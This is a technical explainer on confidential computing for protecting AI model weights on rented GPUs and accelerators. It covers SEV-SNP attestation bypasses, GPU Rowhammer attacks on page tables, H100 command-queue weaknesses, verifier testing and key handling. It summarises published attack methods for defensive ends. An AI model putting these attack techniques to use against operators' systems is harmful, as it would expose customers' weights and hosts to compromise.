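SEV-SNP depends on a table in ordinary memory that records who may use each page. AMD's security processor fills in this table when SEV-SNP starts, and the hardware checks it to keep the hypervisor from changing a customer's memory. An interconnect called Infinity Fabric routes data between the dies of an EPYC CPU. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the routing rules and is then supposed to have the security processor lock them.

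Schlüter and colleagues used altered firmware that left the rules unlocked and diverted the security processor's writes so that the table never received its protective entries. The security processor didn't check the lock and reported that SEV-SNP had started successfully. In one experiment, the researchers ran a modified virtual machine and replaced its recorded hash with the hash of a genuine one. The security processor then used its own unaltered key to sign a report that matched the genuine machine, so the signature was valid. This worked every time.

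In another experiment, they waited until a virtual machine had passed attestation and then switched on its debug mode, which let the hypervisor read and write all of its memory. This took 1.59 milliseconds on average over 1,006 trials, and the virtual machine had no way to detect it.

The researchers reported the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to AMD in August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* says the security processor's firmware failed to check the lock, and rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10. Its summary mentions only some products based on Zen 5, the only generation Schlüter and colleagues had tested. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the advisory AMD published in April 2026 also lists updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4, so owners of older CPUs should install them too.

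Schlüter and colleagues also found a deeper cause. The interconnect applies its device rules to the security processor's memory traffic before its memory rules. They couldn't tell whether fixing this would require new hardware, but they expect that checking the lock in firmware and rechecking the memory map would together stop the attack.

### Whether a customer can tell that a CPU is patched

A customer can look for the fix in the version number that the CPU attests. For the Zen 3 generation, known as EPYC Milan, Thomas-Krenn's *AMD Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a minimum of 29 for one part of this number. An unpatched CPU shouldn't be able to claim version 29, because AMD ties the signing key to the version. The security processor starts from a secret in the fuses and hashes it repeatedly, so that for each layer of firmware

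$$k_{v-1} = \mathrm{Hash}(k_v)$$

where $k_v$ is the value for version $v$. Firmware with version 29 can compute the value for version 28 with one more hash. Firmware with version 28 can't go in the other direction.

However, this protection has failed on Milan. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which the chain of hashes starts. Like the separate attack found at ETH Zurich, theirs needs only software. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite the flash memory that holds the firmware, for example through the BMC.

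Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a boot code flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They then found that the chip prevented software from reading its most sensitive fuses but not from changing them, which let them recover the chip's secret. Anyone who has that secret can sign a report for any firmware version, so an unpatched Milan server could pass as a patched one even if a customer required version 29.

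AMD published a security brief on the boot code attack after an embargo ended on 12 May 2026. No update can change a secret that an attacker has already copied, so the surest protection for a customer with very valuable weights is to avoid Milan servers. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes another attack on SEV-SNP that also affects newer EPYC CPUs, in which the hypervisor misleads the security processor by rerouting its memory traffic.

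This affects anyone who uses an H100 in such a server, even if the GPU is genuine and fully up to date. With a forged CPU report, the provider could start a virtual machine whose verifier always passes the GPU. The provider could also leave the customer's virtual machine intact, wait for both attestations to succeed, and then read the model and the GPU's session keys from that machine's memory.

Customers should therefore use their own machine to check the CPU's report, reject versions without the fix, and only then rely on the GPU's result. A flaw in SEV-SNP can't undermine ITX's reports, because they don't depend on the host's CPU.

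Intel's TDX is the other option for H100 owners. Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test it because Intel doesn't document how TDX checks the routing. They cite a Google review that considered malicious start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness. That is mildly reassuring, though the reviewers also complained about missing specifications and source code.

### Attesting execution as well as loading

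Even an accurate report covers only what the device loaded. A GPU program can have a bug that lets an oversized input overwrite a function's return address. An attacker can then choose which code the GPU runs next, without changing the program's hash.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, July 2026) presents a way to detect such attacks by attesting a program's control flow, the order in which its parts run. Most of the team work at NVIDIA. On a trusted machine, WarpGuard first divides each GPU program into short blocks of instructions and maps the permitted jumps between them. It then inserts code that records each block as it runs, and a verifier checks whether the map allows every jump.

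A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a separate record for each would overwhelm its memory. The hardware groups threads into "warps" of 32, which normally execute the same instruction together, so WarpGuard has one thread write a 16-byte record for the entire warp. This cuts the number of records by up to a factor of 32. When threads in a warp take different branches, each subgroup gets its own record.

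WarpGuard also records every launch of a GPU program, including the program's hash, the number of threads and the place in the CPU's code that requested the launch. The record is meant to catch an attacker who substitutes one genuine program for another. For example, an attacker might make a robot load an approved image model that was trained for a different task and rarely reports an obstacle.

The team tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices, by reproducing a published attack. The hijacked program jumped into another of its own functions. The verifier detected the jump because it wasn't on the map, even though all the blocks the program ran were. The team had added an unused call to the target function so that WarpGuard would monitor it. A jump into code outside the map might leave no record.

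The rest of the design is less well tested. The prototype collects records from the CPU but doesn't check them, and it prints the list of launches for a person to inspect. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that the list would expose substituted programs and altered launch settings, but they didn't demonstrate this.

| Workload | Slowdown when recording every block | Slowdown when recording only functions |
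|---|---|---|
| Eight AI models (inference) | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |
| SPECaccel, a set of standard GPU benchmarks | 2.4 to 128 times (mean 39.3) | 1.2 to 113 times (mean 26.7) |

Lindenmeier and colleagues call these overheads moderate, and a robot that needs only a few images per second may well tolerate them. A laboratory training a large model would not, since even the lowest overhead for AI models would nearly double the computing time. Most of the slowdown comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. CPUs have tracing hardware that can keep the overhead below 5%, and the team recommends similar hardware for future GPUs.

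WarpGuard also assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against a hostile host. It doesn't support GPU programs that a framework such as PyTorch generates at run time. Its records stay in GPU memory until the CPU collects them, so a hijacked program could overwrite them first. For now, it is a promising way to watch for hijacked jobs on small devices, but it doesn't replace the isolation that a data centre needs.

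### Testing a verifier

A customer can test a verifier without breaking any cryptography. As with secure boot, the customer starts with a machine that passes and introduces one fault at a time. The verifier must reject every case below.

| Test | Mistake it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Record a genuine report and replay it in answer to a new challenge | Verifier checks the signature but not the challenge |
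| Present a certificate that the vendor has revoked | Verifier doesn't check revocation |
| Block the connection to the revocation service | Verifier treats a missing answer as approval |
| Change one reference value, and repeat this for each measurement | Verifier skips some of the measurements |
| Install genuine but outdated firmware | Verifier has no minimum version |
| Combine a valid GPU report with a report from an unpatched CPU | Verifier ignores the CPU's version |

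To test how the verifier handles a changed measurement, it is better to change the reference values than the report. Editing the report makes its signature check fail, so the verifier never compares the measurements. NVIDIA signs the reference values too, so the tester needs a test version of the verifier that accepts reference files signed with the tester's own key. The production version must not accept that key.

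To test revocation, the tester can ask the vendor for a revoked sample certificate or set up a stand-in revocation service that the test version trusts.

The outdated firmware should be a release the vendor previously published, with valid signatures and reference values, because the verifier would reject an invented version for lacking these rather than for being outdated. If the chip's anti-rollback protection blocks the old release from starting, the tester can instead raise the verifier's minimum version above the current one and check that the verifier rejects the machine.

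In each case, the tester should also check what happens after the refusal. On the H100, switching the GPU to its ready state is a separate step after the verifier's result, so a badly written script could ignore a failure and send the model anyway.

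## Locking runtime settings against the host and running jobs

A setting can change after the attestation report is signed, so another mechanism has to keep it fixed while the job runs. Either the hardware refuses changes, or a management processor must approve each one.

Some runtime settings have to change after start-up, so the designer has to decide for each setting when it may change and who or what may change it. For example, an operator may need to lower the power limit when a data centre gets too hot, and the driver sets up new memory maps for every job.

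### Three classes of settings

The manufacturer writes factory settings into fuses before the chip ships, and nobody should be able to change them afterwards. These settings include the hash of the vendor's public key, the chip's identity key and the setting that closes the debug port.

Locked settings can change only between jobs. Management firmware writes them early in start-up and then sets a lock bit. The hardware then ignores further writes until the next reset. Good candidates for locking are the boundaries of protected memory, the switch for confidential mode and the rules that route traffic inside the chip. The lock should also bind the management firmware, so that an attacker who later takes over that firmware can't move the protected region.

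A lock is no use if nobody sets it, as the Fabricked attack on AMD's CPUs showed.

Adjustable settings, such as clock speeds, power limits, page tables and the keys for encrypted data, change while a job runs. The host may request a change, but a management processor should make it, after checking the request against limits that the host can't alter. For example, if the manufacturer has tested a card between 200 and 700 watts, a request for 500 watts is acceptable. A request for a voltage outside the card's tested voltage range should fail, because too little voltage can cause processor errors.

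| Class | Examples | Who may write it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Vendor key hash, identity key, debug fuse | Manufacturer | Once, before shipping |
| Locked | Memory boundaries, confidential mode, routing rules | Management firmware | At start-up, until it sets the lock |
| Adjustable | Power limit, data keys, page tables | Management processor or trusted driver, within fixed limits | At any time |

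A job shouldn't be able to write any of these settings directly.

According to Gu and colleagues, a memory chip attached to the H100 can store the GPU's confidential-mode setting, but a change takes effect only after the next reset. An administrator therefore can't turn off the protection during a running job by changing the stored value. The GPU may start unprotected after the reset, so the customer has to attest it again before sending anything.

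### ITX's trusted mode

ITX takes the strictest approach. In normal operation, the host can reach the IPU's configuration registers and its cores' memory over PCIe, the link between a CPU and its accelerators. Before a confidential job, the CCU (the separate root-of-trust chip) takes that access away. Vaswani and colleagues describe this sequence:

1. The CCU quiesces the IPU, which means waiting until no read or write between host and IPU is still in progress. Otherwise, a write that the host had sent earlier could arrive after the checks.
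2. It switches the IPU into trusted mode by writing to one register. From then on, only the CCU and the microcontroller that manages the board's power can reach the configuration registers and the cores' memory.
3. It wipes the cores' memory, which removes anything the host left there.
4. It measures the configuration registers, including the one that selects the mode, for the attestation report.
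5. The IPU stays in trusted mode until a reset, which also wipes the key registers and the memory.

The CCU must shut the host out before it measures the registers or wipes the memory. Otherwise, the host could change a register after the measurement or refill the memory after the wipe.

The IPU's ordinary resets don't clear the cores' memory, so the customer's data has to be wiped separately when the chip leaves trusted mode. When a job ends normally, the CCU quiesces the chip again, wipes the memory, disables the keys and only then triggers the reset. A hard reset in the middle of a job leaves the CCU no time for this, and the IPU returns to normal mode with the customer's data still in memory. The power controller therefore wipes the memory before it reopens the link to the host. If somebody had replaced that controller's firmware, a well-timed reset could expose the customer's model to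 the host.

Some settings still have to change during the job. Each of the IPU's encryption engines can hold 16 keys, and a job that uses many data streams may need to swap them. The compiler schedules each swap in advance and records it in the job's manifest. At each scheduled point, software on the untrusted host sends the CCU a request to load the next keys. A request at the wrong time makes decryption fail and stops the job, but reveals nothing to the host. The CCU sets the keys for outgoing data at the start and never changes them, so the host has no chance to interfere with them.

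The engines also cross-check their own settings. One set of registers assigns a key to each group of cores, and another assigns a range of addresses to each key. Suppose a hospital's scans are in the range that belongs to key 3, but a corrupted register assigns key 5 to the cores reading them. The engine detects that the address doesn't belong to key 5 and sends a security exception to the CCU over a dedicated wire. To get past this check, an error would have to corrupt both sets of registers in a matching way.

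Vaswani and colleagues' prototype barely exercised this check, because it put all code and data in a single address range. Their engineers confirmed that the hardware behaves as specified, but left attempts to break it for future work. Changing settings was also slow. ITX slowed the largest of three image models by 3% and the smallest by 58%, and nearly all of the slowdown came from programming the encryption engines. Vaswani and colleagues attribute this to unoptimised firmware and expect the overhead to be negligible for training runs that last days or weeks.

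### Reading the H100's registers from the host

The H100 uses a hardware firewall, which NVIDIA calls the BAR0 Decoupler, for the same purpose. BAR0 is a 16-megabyte window through which the host reaches the GPU's control registers. In confidential mode, the firewall closes most of this window but leaves some registers open so the operator can still manage the card.

NVIDIA doesn't publish a list of the open registers. Gu and colleagues therefore wrote a program that played the part of a hostile host and read the entire window, four bytes at a time. This took

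$$\frac{16 \times 2^{20}}{4} = 4{,}194{,}304$$

reads, once with confidential mode off and once with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, so the firewall works and covers nearly the whole window. It also returns zero for most addresses that used to give an error, so neither attackers nor testers can tell a hidden register from an empty address.

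The scan is much weaker evidence about whether the host can change settings, because Gu and colleagues only read the registers. A register that returns zero might still accept a write, and some or all of the 1,042 visible fields might not be writable from the host. Testing write access would be harder, since writing to undocumented registers could crash or damage the GPU.

The count also doesn't measure how much harm the open fields could do, since a single debugging control could undo the other protections, while a temperature reading would be harmless. Gu and colleagues did identify one value the host can still see through the window, a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a memory fault. They consider the risk low because faults are rare. A few other fields appear in NVIDIA's open drivers and tools, but most have no public description.

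Gu and colleagues want NVIDIA to explain what the open fields do and why operators need them. A buyer should also ask who can write to each field, and repeat the scan after firmware updates, because a new release could open registers that were closed before.

ITX avoids most of these questions by closing all its configuration registers to the host. As a result, the operator can manage the chip during a job only through the CCU or the power controller. Cloud providers with thousands of GPUs would probably object, but a short, documented list of read-only fields would meet most of their needs.

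### Sending commands through shared memory

The driver changes many of the H100's settings by sending commands rather than by writing to registers. It puts each command in a queue, and the GPU's control processor reads the queue. In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the private memory of the driver's virtual machine, so the queue has to be in memory that the host can read and change.

The driver encrypts the contents of each command with a key it shares with the control processor, so the host can't read a command or forge a new one. But Gu and colleagues found that the command headers and the queue's read and write pointers are unencrypted. Each header contains a sequence number, a checksum and the number of queue slots the command fills. The pointers determine which command comes next.

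A hostile host can use this metadata to follow what the driver is doing. For example, few types of command fill more than one slot, so the slot count often reveals which type the driver has sent.

The host may also be able to interfere by changing the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the control processor run commands in the wrong order, repeat them or skip them. For example, the driver might send one command to narrow a job's memory map and another to start the job. If the control processor skipped the first, the job would start with the old, wider map, even though every command the processor received was genuine.

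Gu and colleagues present this as a possible attack and don't report carrying it out. Whether it would work depends on what the control processor checks. The processor would detect a missing or repeated command if it refused any command whose sequence number was out of order and the host couldn't alter that number unnoticed. The checksum may not help, because anyone who changes the data can usually recompute it. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the metadata as well as the commands, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA.

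SEC2, the H100's third management processor, has a similar weakness. Its queue and pointers are in unprotected shared memory, so a host could try to direct it to commands the host had written. SEC2 should refuse these because the driver signs its genuine commands. For other memory-management work, NVIDIA has moved the queues into the GPU's protected memory, where the host can't reach the pointers.

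A setting in shared memory is less secure than one in a locked register because its safety depends on how carefully the reader checks it. The hardware blocks every write to a locked register, so the value that the CCU or a similar processor measured is still the value in use. Shared memory can change at any moment, so a processor that takes settings from it has to copy each one to private memory, verify who sent it, and check that it is new, complete and in the right order. Omitting any of these steps creates a flaw. Even if encryption protects against forged commands, the processor still has to check for missing ones.

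Designers should therefore keep locked settings in registers and use shared memory only for requests. After sending a security-critical command, the driver should also wait for an authenticated reply confirming the new setting before it continues. A host that drops the command can then delay the job but can't make it run with the wrong settings.

### Rowhammer attacks on GPU page tables

A hostile job can't reach the registers or the command queue. But the page tables, which are among the most important settings on a GPU, are in the same memory as the job's own data.

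A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program on an NVIDIA GPU has its own table, which the driver fills in so that the program can reach only its own data. Each entry holds a physical location and a few flags, including two bits that determine whether the location is in the GPU's memory or the host's. If one bit of an entry changes, the program may be able to read and write memory that isn't its own.

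Rowhammer changes such bits without writing to them. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Opening one row repeatedly drains a little charge from the rows next to it, and if this happens often enough before the chip refreshes them, a bit flips. The attacker only needs permission to read their own memory.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. The attack used the flipped bits to damage a machine-learning model's weights and reduce its accuracy. Three later attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge (both from April 2026) and GPUBreach, changed page tables instead.

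In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped a bit in the attacking program's own page table so that an entry pointed to another part of a page table. The program could then rewrite its memory map and reach everything on the GPU. The program copied secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library and weights from a language model. It also changed a single branch in one of NVIDIA's mathematical libraries, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero.

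GPUBreach could also take over the host, even with the server's IOMMU switched on. This unit limits which parts of the server's memory a device can reach, and GDDRHammer and GeForge only worked with it off. The GPUBreach program altered data that the GPU was allowed to write and that NVIDIA's driver used without enough checking, and so gained full control of the operating system. This part of the attack worked on driver versions 545 to 580.

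The attacker needed to run an ordinary program on the card, with unified memory available and error correction off. Unified memory lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and most shared systems offer it. Error correction uses 6.25% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that left error correction off by default on cards of this type.

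NVIDIA's main recommendation against Rowhammer is to switch on error correction. This stopped all four earlier attacks, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) showed that it is no longer enough. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, which divert the memory chip's built-in defence. GPUThor spends more time on the rows next to the target and flips far more bits.

| Attack | Bit flips per memory bank on an A6000 | Works with error correction on | Takes over a host with its IOMMU on |
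|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | No | Not attempted |
| GeForge | 2.2 | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | No | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | No | No |
| GPUThor | 14,311 | Yes | Yes, using a three-bit error |

The teams measured their flip counts separately, with error correction off. GPUThor also worked on the A4000, A4500 and A5000, but Lin and colleagues rented those cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to switch error correction on. They could therefore test error correction only on their own A6000.

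They concluded from that card's behaviour that it stores one byte of error-correction data for every 16 bytes of memory. This is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look the same as one, in which case the GPU tries to correct the error by flipping a fourth bit that was fine, and lets the program continue.

In four memory banks, Lin and colleagues found 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one three-bit error that it missed. The three-bit error was in a usable position and let them take over the host even with its IOMMU on. By their figures, the card has more than 300 other banks, which may well contain more such errors.

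The attack can also use errors that the GPU detects. The GPU stops all programs after such an error, but this takes up to 10 milliseconds, and the attack needs less than 1 millisecond. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. This version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off, which Lin and colleagues say is a common default on Ubuntu Linux.

Error correction is still worth having because it slows the attack, which gives an operator a chance to notice. On the same A6000, GPUThor took about a minute with error correction off. With it on, the attacker needed four days to find suitable errors and then less than two minutes to carry out the attack.

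These results apply to cards with GDDR6 memory. The H100 and NVIDIA's other large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested. Nobody has yet shown that a job can change an H100's page tables in this way.

It would be wrong to treat HBM as immune, though.

The first attack on the A6000 produced two bit flips per bank, and a year later GPUThor produced thousands on the same model. NVIDIA's July 2025 security notice indicates that several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, but an attacker who managed to flip three bits could still get past their error correction. Lin and colleagues list the effect of NVIDIA's confidential mode on GPUBreach as unknown.

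The team reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. They reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked for confidentiality until 25 August, when it planned to publish a new notice.

Restricting who may write to the page tables wouldn't stop these attacks, because Rowhammer changes an entry without writing to it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the driver keep page tables in a separate part of memory, away from any row that a job can open. The GPU could also store a message authentication code with the entries and reject any entry that fails the check. This second defence is stronger because it works whatever caused the bit to change, but it would probably need new hardware.

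### Privileged components that act for an attacker

In the last stage of GPUBreach, the attacking program did not have permission to change the operating system's memory, but NVIDIA's driver did. The program got the driver to make the changes by giving it false data. Security researchers call a privileged component misused in this way a confused deputy.

An accelerator can also be a confused deputy, because it can often reach memory that the program using it can't. If the program gives it an address and the accelerator checks only its own right to use that address, the program can reach everything the accelerator can. In May 2026, researchers at New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara reported making six of seven edge accelerators misuse their privileges. Edge accelerators run models on small devices such as cameras, so this result is only weak evidence of how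 common the flaw is in data-centre GPUs.

Designers of management processors should still take the warning seriously. A processor with as much access as the H100's control processor should check every request against the caller's rights. It also needs a reliable way to identify the caller, such as a separate key for each one.

### Detecting a changed setting

Locks and checks can fail, so an operator also needs a way to notice when a setting has changed. The following procedure assumes that the host may be hostile:

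1. List the settings that affect security. For each one, record its class, its expected value or range, and who may write it. The vendor has to supply most of this. Where it won't, the operator can record the values on a machine known to be sound and investigate any difference.
2. Have a management processor read the settings directly from the hardware. A compromised driver could report whatever values the customer expects to see.
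3. Confirm that every lock is set before recording the first measurements, and include the lock bits in them.
4. Request new signed measurements at unpredictable times during the job, each with a new random challenge. Locked settings must match the first report exactly, while adjustable ones must be within their permitted range.
5. Count the writes to each sensitive register, using a hardware counter that only a reset can clear, and include the count in the signed report.
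6. Monitor the memory's error counters, and check the authentication codes on page tables if the accelerator has them.
7. If anything is wrong, stop sending data and keys, end the job, and reset the chip in a way that wipes its memory. Attest it again before restarting, and keep the evidence on a machine that the host can't reach.

The write counter is there because an attacker can change a setting briefly and then restore it. If the operator checks once at a random moment in each interval of length $T$, the chance of catching a single change that lasts for time $d$ is

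$$P = \frac{d}{T}$$

for $d$ shorter than $T$. With one check a minute, a change that lasts one second has a 1 in 60 chance of being caught. Checking more often helps only a little against an attack as fast as Fabricked, which needed only milliseconds to switch on a debug mode. With a counter, the length of the change doesn't matter. If the count rises from 12 to 14 between two reports, somebody has written to the register twice, even if both reports show the correct value.

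Error counters may reveal Rowhammer, which a write counter can't detect. An attacker looking for usable errors on the A6000 is likely to cause many errors that the card corrects and counts. Lin and colleagues point out that even an ordinary user can read this count with NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool. An operator who investigates a sudden rise could interrupt the four days of preparation. The card keeps this count only when error correction is on.

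H100 customers can carry out only part of this procedure. Some records in the GPU's attestation report cover its configuration, so requesting a new report during a long job may reveal a change to the settings. Customers would first need to ask NVIDIA which settings the records include, and whether the GPU measures them again for each report or repeats the values from start-up.

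## Protecting model weights while they are loaded and used

Once the settings are locked, the host can't reach the accelerator's protected memory. The weights still have to travel through the host to get there, and the compute cores then have to read them.

Suppose a laboratory wants to run a model with 500 billion parameters on a rented server. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 1 terabyte (TB). The laboratory encrypts them on its own machines and uploads the encrypted file, but keeps the key. The cloud provider can copy the file but can't read it, so the management processors aren't needed yet.

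### Releasing the key

The laboratory releases the key only after attestation. With an H100, it sends the key to its confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in its private memory and encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. With ITX, it sends the key to the CCU, the separate root-of-trust chip, so the host handles only ciphertext.

For each job, the CCU generates a new key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation report. The laboratory and the CCU each combine their own private key with the other's public key to compute the same shared secret. The laboratory then uses this secret to encrypt the key that decrypts the weights. The host passes these messages along but can't compute the secret. If it replaced the CCU's public key with its own, the report's signature would no longer match.

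In a training job, each party also sends the CCU a random number. The CCU combines these numbers into the keys that encrypt the trained model and its checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The checkpoint key is new for each run as long as at least one party chose a new number.

A provider could record the key exchange and keep it with the encrypted weights. ITX computes the shared secret with elliptic curves, so a provider with a large quantum computer could one day recover the secret and decrypt the weights. Unlike forging a firmware signature, this attack would still work years after the job ended, although by then the weights might not be worth much.

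### Encrypted frames in ITX

ITX protects the weights on their way into the chip with authenticated encryption, which hides data and also reveals any change to it. The method, AES-GCM, splits the data into frames. Each frame has three parts:

- a 16-byte counter value, which must be different for every frame encrypted with the same key
- the ciphertext
- a 16-byte tag, computed from the rest of the frame and the key

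A frame can be at most 1,024 bytes, the largest read that the PCIe link supports. A full frame carries 992 bytes of data, and the counter value and tag add about 3%. A 1 TB model would need about a billion frames. The compiler sets each frame's counter value by combining an identifier for the data stream with the frame's position in that stream.

The CCU loads the keys into encryption engines between the PCIe link and the compute cores, then starts a small loading program on every core. The engines and the cores, not the CCU, carry out the transfer. Each of the four engines handles 16 gigabytes per second (GB/s), far more than a small management processor could.

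When a core requests frame 7, for example, an engine checks the frame's tag, decrypts the frame and passes it to the core. If the host has changed even a single bit, the tag doesn't match, and the CCU can end the job. But the host could also send an unaltered frame 8 instead. Its tag would match because the frame is genuine, so the receiver must also check that the counter value is the one it expected.

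Using a counter value twice with the same key would be disastrous. AES turns the key and the counter value into a stream of random-looking bits, $S$, and combines it with the data $P$ to give the ciphertext:

$$C = P \oplus S$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If two frames share a key and a counter value, they also share $S$, and anyone who has both ciphertexts can cancel it out:

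$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus S) \oplus (P_2 \oplus S) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

For example, let $P_1 = 0110$, $P_2 = 0011$ and $S = 1100$. The ciphertexts are $1010$ and $1111$, and their XOR is $0101$. An attacker who already knows $P_1$ computes $0101 \oplus 0110 = 0011$, which is $P_2$.

Counter reuse could easily happen with model weights. Suppose a company encrypts a public model and then its own secret fine-tuned version with the same key and counter values. The attacker can download the public model, so they know $P_1$ for every frame and can recover the entire secret model. With AES-GCM, a repeated counter value also helps the attacker forge tags.

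Vaswani and colleagues rely on software to prevent repeated values. Their compiler never assigns the same value twice, and a program can write each frame of a stream only once. A compiler bug could therefore expose the weights even if the CCU and the encryption engines worked correctly.

### NVIDIA's protected memory and session keys

In confidential mode, an H100 holds the weights in the Compute Protected Region, the part of GPU memory that the host can't access. Copy engines, the hardware units that move data into and out of this region, decrypt and check incoming data and encrypt outgoing data.

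The customer's software encrypts each piece of the weights and puts it in a staging buffer that the host can see. A copy engine fetches the piece, checks it and decrypts it into the protected region. Gu and colleagues had to infer this route for model weights because CUDA is closed source. Asad and Grunseid (2026) provide some support for it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They monitored the decryption function in the virtual machine while 8.25 gibibytes of data came back from a Blackwell GPU, and counted 17,505 calls, which processed 8.44 gibibytes. This suggests that all the data crossed the link encrypted, at least from the GPU to the virtual machine.

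The management processors set up these transfers but don't carry them out. The master secret that the driver shares with the control processor yields 44 session keys:

| Part of the GPU | What its keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| Control processor | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and signatures for user programs (2), for the driver (2) and for wiping memory (2) | 6 |
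| Eight copy engines | Each direction (2), for user programs and for the driver (2), on each engine (8) | 32 |

Separate keys limit the damage if one leaks. For example, a user program that gives away its copy-engine keys doesn't expose the driver's traffic. But anyone who obtains the master secret can derive all 44 keys.

The counters also prevent replays. Each channel through a copy engine has one counter per direction, which goes up after every encryption. If the host resends an old message, the GPU checks it using a newer counter value, so the tag doesn't match. Channels on the same engine share keys, so their counter values must never overlap.

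Encryption doesn't hide how much data is moving. The driver sends some data through the control processor, and Gu and colleagues logged 4,394 of these transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of up to 256 bytes all took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took much longer, so a host that timed the transfers could estimate their size. This might reveal what kind of work the GPU is doing, but it wouldn't reveal the weights.

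### Where the weights are readable

Gu and colleagues write that the weights are not encrypted in GPU memory, and the SL5 draft also treats data in accelerator memory as unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted there, but they measured only speed and did not audit security. Gu and colleagues are the better source on this point because they studied the GPU's architecture.

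An attacker who could probe the memory directly could read the decrypted weights. The tags that protect the weights in transit can't detect changes made after decryption, such as a bit flipped by Rowhammer.

A 1 TB model doesn't fit on one GPU. Asad and Grunseid's server has eight Blackwell B200 GPUs with 183 GB of usable memory each, so each GPU would hold about 125 GB of the weights. The compute cores then have to exchange intermediate results over links between the chips, and in some training methods they also exchange the weights this way.

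ITX doesn't encrypt these links, although Vaswani and colleagues propose adding encryption engines in a later generation. The H100 doesn't encrypt its NVLink connections either. Blackwell encrypts them in hardware, so its compute cores can send data as usual.

| Place | ITX prototype | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's CPU memory | Encrypted | Readable inside the confidential virtual machine | Readable inside the confidential virtual machine |
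| Link from host to accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Links between accelerators | Readable | Readable | Encrypted |

NVIDIA says its next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 extends this protection to all the CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections in a 72-GPU rack. This remains a vendor's claim until independent researchers have tested it.

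When a job frees memory on an H100, the driver writes and signs a list of commands to overwrite that memory. SEC2 checks the signature and carries out the commands. The host can't alter the list, but it can read the commands and learn which memory the job has just freed. At the end of a session, SEC2 can perform a GPU reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it again.

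Deleting the session keys also protects any encrypted data that the host copied from the staging buffers, since nobody can decrypt it without them. But it doesn't protect the original encrypted file on the provider's disk. That file has its own key, which the laboratory has to keep secret for as long as the weights are valuable.

### What the protection costs

In 2022 tests, ITX added less than 5% overhead. The 2024 study *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* measured less than 7% overhead on the H100 for most typical language-model queries and almost none for the largest models.

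On Blackwell, the cost depends mainly on the software and on how much data the GPUs exchange. Asad and Grunseid compared the same jobs on the same server with confidential computing on and off:

| Job on B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Running a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
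| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with standard software | 35% to 39% |

The large difference between standard and adapted software comes from the commands that launch programs on the GPU. In confidential mode, each command goes through an encrypted channel to the control processor, so a launch takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation, which took 181 launches. Confidential mode increased the step's duration from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When they recorded the entire step in advance and launched it with a single command, confidential mode increased its duration only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds.

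A designer should therefore keep the management processor out of frequent operations. It can set up the keys and memory once, and the compute plane should then be able to run without it for as long as possible.

The overhead during training comes entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs, and better software doesn't remove it. Processing more data at once doesn't reduce it either, because the GPUs then exchange more data too.

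Loading the weights takes longer as well. Each GPU receives encrypted data at about 10 GB/s because a single CPU core encrypts the data for that GPU. Eight GPUs loading 125 GB each in parallel would need about 12.5 seconds, if the disks could keep up. This delay hardly matters for a server that runs the same model for days.

Confidential mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a job is slow. NVIDIA's profiling tools stop tracing GPU programs, and precise timers become unreliable, because both could leak information about protected data.

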